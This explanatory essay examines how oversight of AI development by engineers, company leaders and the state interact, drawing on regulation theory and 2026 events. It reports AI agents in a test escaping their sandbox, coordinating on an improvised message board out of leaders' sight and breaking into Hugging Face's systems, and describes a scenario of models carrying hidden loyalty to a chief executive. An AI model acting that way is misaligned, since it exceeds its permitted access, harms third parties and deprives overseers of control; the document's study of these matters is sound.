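# Oversight of AI development by engineers, company leaders and the state

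## Who oversees AI development: engineers, company leaders and the state

Oversight of AI development means finding out whether an AI system is dangerous while people are still building and testing it, and deciding how to respond. A few companies train the most capable general systems, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. They train a model with enormous amounts of data and computing power, test it, and then release it or keep it for internal use. Problems can arise at any of these stages, and the staff best placed to notice them usually lack the authority to stop the work.

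Oversight of AI development happens at several levels at once. In workplace-level oversight, technical staff review the safety of their own work, object to it, report it or stop it. In leadership-level oversight, a company's executives, board or board committees make safety decisions. In state-level oversight, a government body makes safety decisions, and its role ranges from inspection and licensing to running an AI project outright. The question is how strengthening leadership-level and state-level oversight affects workplace-level oversight.

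### From a log file to a regulator

An invented case shows how the levels of oversight connect. An engineer at a large AI company reads the logs of an overnight training run and sees that the model has been fetching pages from the internet. It should have been working inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet connection. Most of the steps that follow come from OpenAI's published rules and can be checked against a real incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

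At first, only the engineer knows that something is wrong with a run, and she may not notice it. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters in July 2026 that the company often runs several evaluations at once, producing data too fast for employees to watch every system in real time. An engineer who notices a problem can tell her colleagues, but whether she can stop the run depends on the company. OpenAI now has something close to stop-work authority, a worker's recognised right to halt an activity that seems unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when automated monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule applies only after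 an alarm, so an engineer who suspects a problem without one still has to persuade somebody to act.

Suppose an engineer takes an unexpected result to her team. Half a dozen people then know about it and have to work out the cause, which could be a badly configured network or a model that has worked around its restrictions. The team member leading the experiment can stop it, but also has a deadline to meet.

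In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) taking part in an improvised message board on a shared server, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using the server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. The server failed on July 4, and the company opened a security incident the next day. Yet the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or what the traffic between agents meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Tests resumed on July 7. Within a week, agents had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models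 and data.

Employees low in the company had knowledge that did not reach the people running the response, which was a failure of communication between levels. The responders who did have some of that knowledge in June judged that the test could go on. That was a separate failure of workplace-level oversight itself, and nothing in OpenAI's account links it to pressure from above.

In the invented case, the team takes the matter seriously and writes to the company's safety group. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, the group reviews test results and safeguards and makes recommendations. It cannot block a decision, because leadership may decide without it, and the policy expressly denies it the ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints its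 members for one-year terms. Any employee may raise a concern about a breach of the policy and may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. The engineer can therefore learn what the group advised, but she has no part in the decision.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes that decision and may accept the remaining risk. By this point, they are probably reading a one-page summary instead of the log file. Executives can stop almost any work. In August 2026, OpenAI's executives paused one stage of training on the company's latest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety, and notes that company policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical"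 level of risk. Leaders can also withdraw such commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it, but rolled back that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's board sits above the executives and may reverse a decision or order a different course, so it formally holds the strongest veto inside the company. However, the board's information comes partly from the people it oversees. Company leadership briefs the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, objected that under an earlier version of this arrangement, the chief executive controlled who sat in the safety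 groups, while the board depended on those groups for the information it needed to check the chief executive. The 2025 policy gives the board the right to demand reports but lets leadership keep control of appointments to the safety groups.

The regulator is usually the last to learn of an incident. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. Under this policy, an incident can come to light in several ways, including an employee's escalation. The company then assesses its severity, investigates, determines whether any law requires a report, and if so reports to the authorities by the deadline. The state therefore learns what the company has judged reportable, and the statute determines whether the state may then order a halt.

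Governments have found out in other ways. By the time OpenAI alerted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, according to Reuters. When OpenAI decided to delay its Astra model the following month, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration. The remaining way is for an engineer to tell the government directly.

### Information, voice and veto

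Discussions of who "oversees" AI tend to treat three powers as one, though they are separate in this case. Information is knowledge of the danger, voice is the ability to raise it with someone who can act, and veto is the power to stop the work whether or not anyone else agrees. The engineer has the most information and the least veto, while the board is in roughly the opposite position, so the engineer needs a voice that reaches the board.

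Employees can voice their concerns freely and still have no power to veto company decisions. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026, employees at several companies discussed the risks in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Executives had heard the staff's concerns, but they still decided whether to slow down and on what conditions.

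Engineers may hold more power than the organisation chart shows. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that very few people can extend what the best models do, that a company that loses them may not recover, and that they know the technology well enough to tell which fixes would help and which would backfire. The commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, but employees have more power when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, and within days Altman was back and the board was being replaced. The employees had overturned the board's decision without a formal veto. However, they acted to restore a chief executive, which is weak evidence that engineers would or could do the same to stop a dangerous model.

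Information is also the hardest of the three for outsiders to replace. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported staff fears about models that neither company had released. A government with full legal power to forbid a release would still need someone to tell it what an unreleased model can do.

### Channels and culture

Companies try to get employees to speak up by setting up internal channels, such as a hotline, an anonymous form or a named officer, for reporting concerns outside the ordinary chain of command. In whistleblowing, which is broader, someone with inside knowledge reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it, such as a board or a government agency. Safety culture is the shared habits and expectations that determine whether people notice, report and act on dangers at work.

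In this version of the example, the invented company has an excellent reporting channel, with an anonymous form and a written ban on retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern. Nobody has used the form in two years. The engineer knows that the last colleague who held up a training run got no thanks and was doing duller work by spring. Her teammates see models exceed their permitted limits most weeks and have come to regard it as a nuisance. She patches the network setting without reporting the problem. The channel would pass any audit of the company's documents, but the company lacks the culture that would have led her to use it.

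Outside assessments can miss the difference between having a channel for raising concerns and having staff who feel free to use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies on their published safety policies, gives Microsoft 75% for having "a strong speak-up culture". It cites Microsoft's established whistleblower mechanism and a passage from the company's policy promising anonymity and protection from retaliation. Microsoft's staff may well speak up freely, but this evidence shows only that they have a channel for doing so.

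### The claim and how to test it

Crowding out occurs when adding or strengthening oversight at higher levels reduces oversight in the workplace. The claim being tested is that when a company's leaders or a government take on more safety oversight, engineers catch and act on a smaller share of the dangers they encounter than they otherwise would.

The share of dangers that engineers report is a better measure than the number of reports, which can mislead. If reports from engineers drop by half after a company creates a central safety office, the engineers may have stopped looking, or the office may have made the work safer, leaving less to report. To tell these apart, a researcher needs an independent count of the dangers, such as faults planted on purpose or problems that came to light later and that somebody could have seen earlier.

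With such a count, crowding out would show up as engineers reporting a smaller share of problems, taking longer to report them after the first sighting, and explaining their silence by saying that the safety office handles that sort of thing. If one form of oversight instead makes another more effective, the two are complements, and engineers would report a larger share, and sooner, because somebody with authority now answers them. If the levels do not affect each other, the share would stay the same. However, the average share could also stay the same because some teams report less while others report more.

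Even if central oversight crowds out some of the engineers' own efforts, it does not necessarily make AI less safe. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers catch 60 of every 100 dangers and a new central office catches half of those they miss. If the engineers carry on as before, the total rises to 80. If they slacken and catch only 40, the office catches 30 of the remaining 60, and the total is 70, which is still above the original 60. In general, if engineers catch a share $e$ and the office catches a share $c$ of the rest, the total share caught is $e + (1-e)c$. With $c$ at one half, the total would fall below the original 60 only if engineers caught fewer than 20 of every 100 dangers.

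That calculation treats $c$ as fixed, but the case above gives reason to doubt that it is. A central office gets much of its information from engineers. If the engineers catch 40 and the office, with less information, catches a third of the rest instead of half, the total is back to 60, and the company has paid for an office that adds nothing. Much therefore depends on whether the upper levels have their own sources of information.

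"Centralising" can also mean moving power either to a company's leadership or to a state. If power moves to the leadership, an engineer whose bosses ignore her may still have a regulator to turn to. If the state itself runs the project, her employer and the authority she would report to are both parts of the same government. The effect also depends on whether the upper level sets rules or runs the work. OpenAI's 30-minute rule came from the top of the company and gave the decision to pause to the staff on call. A rule requiring an executive's signature for every pause would also come from the top, but it would give that decision to executives. States can also set rules that strengthen company leadership. For example, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the voluntary accord six companies signed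 at the White House in September 2026 asks each to have a board committee review audit reports.

### What the evidence can show

No study has yet measured crowding out inside an AI company, so the case has to rest on other kinds of evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argue that medicine can prioritise randomised trials, but the science of AI is too immature for that, so policy also has to draw on history, modelling and simulation.

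Theory can explain why, and under which conditions, engineers might slacken or speak up under central control, but not how large the effect is. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause because the researcher decides who works under close control, though people in a short study seldom have a career at stake. Workplace statistics cover real jobs with real inspectors, but they have the problem with counts described above. Accident investigations can reconstruct who knew what and when, but they begin from failures, so they miss the warnings that prevented accidents.

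Evidence from AI companies is more directly relevant to the question, but there is less of it. Governance documents and laws establish who holds which formal powers. Surveys record what staff say they would do, and known cases come mostly from people who did speak up, so an engineer who patched a setting without reporting it would appear in none of these sources. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was centralising its incident response, with set triggers for escalation and clearer rules on who may pause work. Counting what its engineers noticed and reported before and after that change would provide the first direct measurement, although the break-in that prompted the reform will also have made staff more alert, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

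## Theories of how central oversight affects review by engineers

Most theories of how central oversight affects the people below it come from research on drug companies, nuclear plants and ordinary offices. Some predict that engineers will check less once a central body checks too. Others predict that engineers will check more, or that their warnings will be taken more seriously.

### How central oversight could weaken review

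When a decision moves up a hierarchy, information about the danger has to move up too. Each person who passes on a report shortens it, and many have a reason to soften it, because bad news reflects badly on their own team. If four managers each pass on 80% of what matters, only about 41% reaches the top. The leaders then respond to a milder problem than the one the engineer found. If this happens often enough, she may decide that reporting achieves little and stop looking for problems.

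Companies also withhold information from the state on purpose. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives. One American drug executive said that staff had instructions to answer only what inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked, but the company's own compliance staff could "ask anyone anything and expect an answer". A quality manager at one company suspected that laboratory staff who measured a drug at 80% of its proper strength would assume the test was faulty and record 100%, so the manager slipped in weak samples to see whether they noticed. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do that. These are only a few accounts, but they suggest that information loss hampers oversight by the state more than oversight by a company's leaders.

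Another argument is that central oversight could lead engineers to check less carefully because they know somebody else is checking. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Unlike spare parts in a machine, guards know about one another, and each may do less in the belief that the others will make up for it. Sagan calls this tendency "social shirking." An engineer might likewise reason that she can safely spend less effort on checking, since a central reviewer will examine the same work and share the blame for anything they both miss.

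How much harm this does depends on how quickly people slacken as others are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's illustration, in which a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84% effective, four are 76% effective and six are useless. Bunn showed that this collapse results from subtracting a fixed amount for each new guard. If each new guard instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards together are about 92% effective, and the effectiveness of larger forces declines only slowly. Bunn knew of no public data that could show which assumption is right, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

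Drug company executives described to Braithwaite something close to social shirking. A senior Australian executive said that if the company fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. An American executive said that when colleagues disagreed about a product's safety, they sometimes let the FDA decide. Both were managers, so their remarks are weak evidence about whether the scientists under them did less checking.

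Engineers may also check their work because they care about it. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation: a person does something for its own sake, with no other apparent reward. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, set out how outside control can erode it. In their model, a worker chooses a level of performance $P$ by weighing its benefits $B$ against its costs $C$. A superior chooses a level of intervention $E$, which may be a payment, a command or a threat of punishment. A little more intervention changes performance by

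$$\frac{dP^*}{dE} = \frac{B_{PE} - C_{PE}}{C_{PP} - B_{PP}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. $C_{PE}$ is the effect of intervention on the cost of working a little harder. It is negative when intervention makes slacking risky, and this disciplining effect raises performance. $B_{PE}$ is the effect of intervention on what the worker gains from working a little harder, including satisfaction. It is negative when intervention reduces that satisfaction, and performance falls if this loss is larger than the disciplining effect.

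Frey and Jegen expect intrinsic motivation to fall when people experience an intervention as controlling, because they feel less free and less appreciated, and to grow when they experience it as supportive. A rule that lets an engineer pause a training run might therefore make her more vigilant, while a rule that requires an executive's signature might make her less so. Frey (1993) argued in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* that people who have a personal relationship with a superior take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust, while in more abstract relationships its disciplining effect is likely to dominate. By that reasoning, a chief executive who starts checking up on long-standing colleagues does more damage than a distant regulator. Sliwka (2007) considers a slower effect, in which the choice between control and trust changes how attractive a job is and so what kinds of people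 hold it.

Researchers disagreed about the evidence for this theory when Frey and Jegen wrote. One review of the psychological experiments had called crowding out largely a myth. A later review of 68 experiments found that rewards did undermine motivation, but only for tasks that people already found interesting. Those experiments tested rewards rather than safety supervision. If the finding also applies to supervision, central control is more likely to weaken an engineer's motivation to investigate strange model behaviour than her motivation to read routine logs.

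Central oversight also takes up time that engineers could spend on review. A distant overseer can assess a document more easily than an engineer's judgement, so companies have a reason to spend working hours producing documents. Braithwaite reported that American coal companies prepared about 90% of their dust control plans by filling in a questionnaire from the mine safety agency. Braithwaite presented this as good news about the cost of approving plans, because most took only a couple of days of agency staff time, while an innovative plan could take thirty. That difference may also explain why a mine would use the questionnaire even if somebody on site had a better idea.

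### How central oversight could strengthen review

An engineer who wants to delay a release usually has to weigh a possible harm against the certain cost of delay. If the law requires a particular test before release, she can point to the law instead. Braithwaite describes a similar effect that helps managers against workers. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Braithwaite observes that companies struggle to make staff wear safety helmets, and do best when managers can say that the government requires it. The law should give an engineer the same authority with a reluctant manager, if she knows what it requires and the requirement is specific enough to settle the argument.

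Support from above can also convince people that resisting is worthwhile. In reply to Sagan, Bunn pointed to guards at some American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose. Each guard might be more willing to fight as part of a larger force. An engineer who expects her managers to overrule her has a similar reason to keep quiet, and a central office that would take her side removes that reason.

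A manager risks little by ignoring an engineer's memo of objection if nobody outside the team will read it, but risks more if an inspector may later ask why it was ignored. The inspector has to know that the memo exists, however. To ensure this, Braithwaite proposed requiring a company's compliance director to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the compliance group, and making it a crime not to. The regulator could then concentrate on the companies that overruled the group most often. The rule would protect an engineer's objection only once the compliance group had adopted it.

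Caution also costs a company less when its competitors have to be equally cautious. Suppose a month's delay costs a company 10 million dollars if its rival releases on time, but 2 million if the rival has to wait as well. An engineer who asks for the delay has to justify a much smaller loss when the rule binds both companies. Altman's statement that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals fits this reasoning. But the loss only shrinks if the rivals obey the rule. Braithwaite cites work by Viscusi and Zeckhauser showing that beyond some point a stricter standard can lower overall performance, because more firms find it cheaper to risk the penalty than to comply. A company that did comply would then bear the full cost of its caution.

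### Regulation that builds on companies' own rules

Braithwaite's reporting duty is part of a scheme called enforced self-regulation. The government requires each company to write safety rules suited to its work, and a regulator approves them or sends them back. An internal compliance group enforces the rules, and government inspectors check that the group is independent and tough. Breaking the company's own rules is an offence. Braithwaite expected companies to be more committed to rules they had written themselves. Frey and Jegen's theory supports this for engineers who help to write the rules. If the legal department alone writes them, engineers have no more freedom than under government rules.

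*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) made enforced self-regulation one option within a broader theory, in which the regulator adjusts its approach to how well a company polices itself. The regulator begins with persuasion, moves up an "enforcement pyramid" of harsher and rarer measures if the company fails, and moves back down if the company improves. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the measures at the top, the less often a regulator will need them. They also propose giving citizens' groups a part in enforcement, because a regulator that cooperates closely with a company may end up serving that company's interests.

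The effect on engineers depends heavily on what the regulator counts as failure. Managers have a reason to listen to their staff if the regulator escalates when a company has suppressed a warning. But if it escalates whenever a company discloses a problem, managers have a reason to avoid hearing about problems.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) analyses rules that require a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, rather than prescribing a technology or a result as conventional regulation does. American food safety rules, for example, require meat processors to find the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit at each one and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best where companies differ too much for one prescribed method and regulators cannot easily measure results. AI development meets both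 conditions, since its methods change quickly and nobody can directly measure how likely a new model is to cause a disaster.

A duty to plan can lead a company to pay for safety review that it would otherwise skip. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. A duty to carry out plans, without a duty to make them, can discourage review. Suppose a risk study costs a company $2 million and the company expects to gain $3 million from the findings it would choose to act on. It would do the study. If the law also forced it to act on unprofitable findings, the expected gain might fall to $1 million, and the company would skip the study or hide the results. An AI company in that position would have a reason to discourage its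 engineers from writing down dangers. Coglianese and Lazer therefore argue that a regulator that enforces plans must also be able to see the data behind them, or companies may treat planning as a "paper exercise".

### Five engineers and a central reviewer

A small calculation shows how much slackening a central reviewer can make up for. Suppose that five engineers check a model independently and each has a 0.3 chance of catching a given flaw. All five miss it with probability $0.7^5$, or about 0.17, so together they catch 83% of flaws. The company then adds a central reviewer who catches half of all flaws. If the engineers keep up their effort, the share caught rises to 92%. If each relaxes to 0.1, it falls to $1 - 0.5 \times 0.9^5$, or 70%, which is worse than having no reviewer. The break-even rate $q$ solves

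$$0.5\,(1-q)^5 = 0.7^5$$

which gives about 0.2. Each engineer's chance of catching a flaw can therefore fall by about a third before the reviewer does net harm.

Whether engineers would relax that far depends partly on how costly vigilance is. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled checkers who all suffer the same punishment if an error gets through, and who each decide how much effort to make. Each checker relaxes as the team grows. If $\rho$ is a checker's chance of missing an error and $c(\rho)$ is the cost of keeping it that low, an extra checker makes the system safer only when

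$$\left|\frac{\rho\, c''(\rho)}{c'(\rho)}\right| > 1$$

This means that when a checker lets the miss rate rise by 1%, the effort required for a little more vigilance must fall by more than 1%. A small relaxation then gives checkers most of the relief, so they have little reason to relax further. If the expression equals 1, the five engineers above would relax to the break-even rate and the central reviewer would add nothing. The model assumes that checkers want only to avoid punishment and effort, so it leaves out the intrinsic motivation in Frey's theory.

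The calculation also assumes that one person's misses are unrelated to another's, but engineers who trained together and use the same tests will tend to miss the same things. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that regulators' reasoning about redundancy predicts its practical effects imperfectly. Suppose that one flaw in five is invisible to all the engineers, and that each engineer catches 37.5% of the rest, so that each still catches 30% of all flaws. The team then catches 72% of flaws instead of 83%. The value of adding a reviewer who catches half of all flaws now depends on how many of those flaws the engineers would miss.

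| Flaws the central reviewer catches | Total caught, engineers at 0.3 | Total caught, engineers at 0.1 | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 72% | 39% | – |
| Only flaws that engineers could also see | 77% | 65% | 0.19 |
| Half of the visible and half of the invisible flaws | 86% | 69% | 0.12 |
| All the invisible flaws and some visible ones | 95% | 74% | 0.09 |

A reviewer with the same blind spots as the engineers adds only 5 percentage points, even if the engineers keep up their effort. A reviewer who can see problems the engineers cannot adds 23 points, and leaves the company slightly better off even if the engineers' effort falls to 0.1.

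A central reviewer can also create a new way for everyone to fail at once. Sagan compares this to an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the others, and assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine also has a 1% chance of failing, an aircraft crashes 1% of the time with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a mistaken all-clear from the central office that persuades everyone else to stop checking. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation to apply Sagan's argument to a growing guard force, where the shared failure was infiltration by terrorists. Infiltration made the system backfire, while social shirking wasted effort and made the effect of infiltration worse.

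### Conditions for harm and help

The theories can be compared by what they predict about a single reform, such as OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to centralise its incident response. Sagan's argument predicts that the change will do harm if engineers assume that the response team is keeping watch on their behalf, but will help if each engineer still answers for her own area and the team runs tests that she cannot. The theory of information loss predicts that the team will make worse decisions if it relies on summaries than if it reads the logs itself. The paperwork argument predicts harm if the team judges engineers by the forms they fill in. Frey's theory predicts that the change will help if engineers see the new rules on pausing work as support for their judgement, and do harm if they see them as a replacement for it.

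A legal duty helps an engineer if it is specific, if it also binds competing companies, and if inspectors learn of the objections that managers overrule. The theory of responsive regulation predicts that state oversight will help review by engineers if the regulator treats a company that discloses a problem more leniently than one that conceals it. The theory of management-based regulation predicts that state oversight will help if the law covers both the study of risks and the action that follows, and will do harm if the law covers only the action.

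Some of these conditions conflict. Slipping weak samples into the laboratory, as the quality manager did, discourages shirking because staff who expect a test will keep checking. But Frey's theory predicts that the same staff would care less about the work if they took the samples as a sign of distrust. Similarly, a precise rule is easier to defend when a deadline is near but leaves an engineer less room to use her own judgement. Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger in either case.

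## Whether a centralised or automated AI project removes employees as a check

An engineer can object to a danger only if she still works on the project and can see what it is building. A government that merged the leading AI companies into one secret project could leave few people in that position, and so could a company that handed most of its research to AI systems. Both worries rest on the many-hands argument. Large abuses of power have needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse or tell somebody, but a small, secret or automated project no longer needs them.

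### The many-hands argument

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Anyone who wants to seize a state must first win over some of these people. The number can be small, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

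People whose help a leader needs can refuse to give it. Davidson and colleagues call human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. They argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect each other to stay loyal too. However, many large organisations have carried out terrible orders with few refusals. Involving more people makes it more likely that somebody will refuse or speak out, but doesn't guarantee it.

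Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a dangerous secret has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 99.8% for 300 people, 45% for 30 and 6% for 3. Real colleagues' decisions are not independent, and adding people would help less if each person left it to others to expose the secret.

Replacing employees with AI could remove the check they provide almost entirely. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The system would then carry out instructions that a person might have balked at, such as building a hidden loyalty to the chief executive into the next generation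 of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty on, until systems that carried it were running inside the government or the army. Davidson and colleagues judged in April 2025 that nobody could easily build such a loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed, because of the technical work required.

A thousand copies of one model are a far weaker safeguard than a thousand employees, because copies with the same training will tend to accept or refuse the same order. This uniformity could also benefit the public. If a developer trained its models to refuse to insert hidden loyalties or bypass security, as Forethought recommends, a chief executive could not persuade the copies one at a time. The effect of automation therefore depends heavily on who decides what the models refuse to do and whether anyone else can verify it.

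### Secrecy and the few people who would know

The coup argument concerns deliberate abuse, but most dangers in AI development are more likely to be mistakes, where nobody gives an order that an engineer could refuse. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo (2025) applies similar reasoning to mistakes in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He guessed that the public typically heard about a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that gap because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown.

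Under that secrecy, a few dozen people would have to find out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated, argued and concluded that it was safe. He expects an AGI project to have disputes with equally high stakes, but with less calculation and more speculation.

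The state's involvement would weaken the position of an employee who disagreed. If the company had kept the president uninformed, an employee who told the White House might get the project stopped. But if the company's leaders had already briefed the president and asked for help with security, Kokotajlo expects the president to see the employee as a traitor. The White House could then suppress or discredit the warning. It would also hesitate to ask outside experts whether the employee was right, since each one might leak information.

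Kokotajlo proposes giving more people the means to check AI developers. Developers would publish the test scores of their internal models and a "safety case", a written argument that the public is not in danger. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models in internal use, and let employees criticise the safety case publicly without clearance. He estimates that such measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The measures would also let some dangerous people learn things sooner, but he thinks rival states would know most of it anyway. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

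A reader commented on the essay that publicity would not change who ended up in power. The reader argued that if developers announced an AGI and tried to let the public decide its goals, the government would take control, or a flawed process would produce a nearly random result. This is a serious objection to the hope that openness would spread power, but a much weaker one to the claim that ten thousand researchers would find faults that thirty people missed.

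AI companies have so far not kept their work completely secret. In November 2026, the press reported employees' fears about unreleased models, but outsiders could not test those models themselves.

### One Western project or several

Merging the Western AI companies could reduce the pressure to skimp on safety, because a single project would have no Western rival to fear. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this benefit is real but probably smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research, and a merger would weaken those reasons.

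The effect of centralisation on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. Even with a longer lead, a pause would be hard to justify if politicians had founded the project to beat China.

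Security may be the better argument for merging. Spies would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could use the government's strongest defences to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. But Forethought expects a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks, and a very large one would have more people and buildings to protect. Dividing the work into compartments to keep spies out also weakens oversight, because engineers can't see each other's work.

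Forethought leans against centralising AI development mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would remove the competitors who have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, and it would work so closely with the US government that each would become less independent of the other. The project's founders could write in safeguards, as Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed for a state project, but its leaders could later drop them, and they would have no such control over a competitor. Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", but it stresses that this is very uncertain and that nobody should be confident of the opposite.

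Merging would also reduce engineers' leverage, which the racing and security arguments don't cover. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to leave because other companies wanted to hire them. An engineer in a single national project could still resign, but she could not take her skills to a competitor, so the project would have less to lose by ignoring her.

### Public ownership

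Supporters of state control also argue that an elected government answers to voters, who will bear most of the risk, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors. According to Futurism, Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course.

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take over the AI companies and pay the owners nothing. He treats this as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He complains that people outside the companies cannot see whether those inside are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud. Changing the owners would not solve this problem, because state-appointed managers would depend on the same engineers, and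 voters would learn more only if the state chose to tell them.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as shareholdings and profit-sharing. He argues that both would have officials choose which companies and technical approaches deserve support, a choice now left to competition. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. Under that arrangement, an engineer's regulator would remain separate from her employer.

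Politicians have mostly discussed partial public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake. President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories in an interview with TIME, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. In the same interview he said he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan reported in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The federal government already holds shares in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

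If the government owned a small stake in an AI company, engineers would still work under the same managers, but the state could respond differently to their warnings. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may become less willing to investigate it. Companies might even offer shares in the hope of political protection. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a related conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Kalash would put any shares in a separate public fund with limited or no voting rights, and would give the government no special power over what the models produce. The agency that received an engineer's report would then have no shares to protect, although the government above it still would.

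### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has also pressured an AI company it does not own. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by the military. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's training and testing had shown Claude was not safe for either purpose.

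On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

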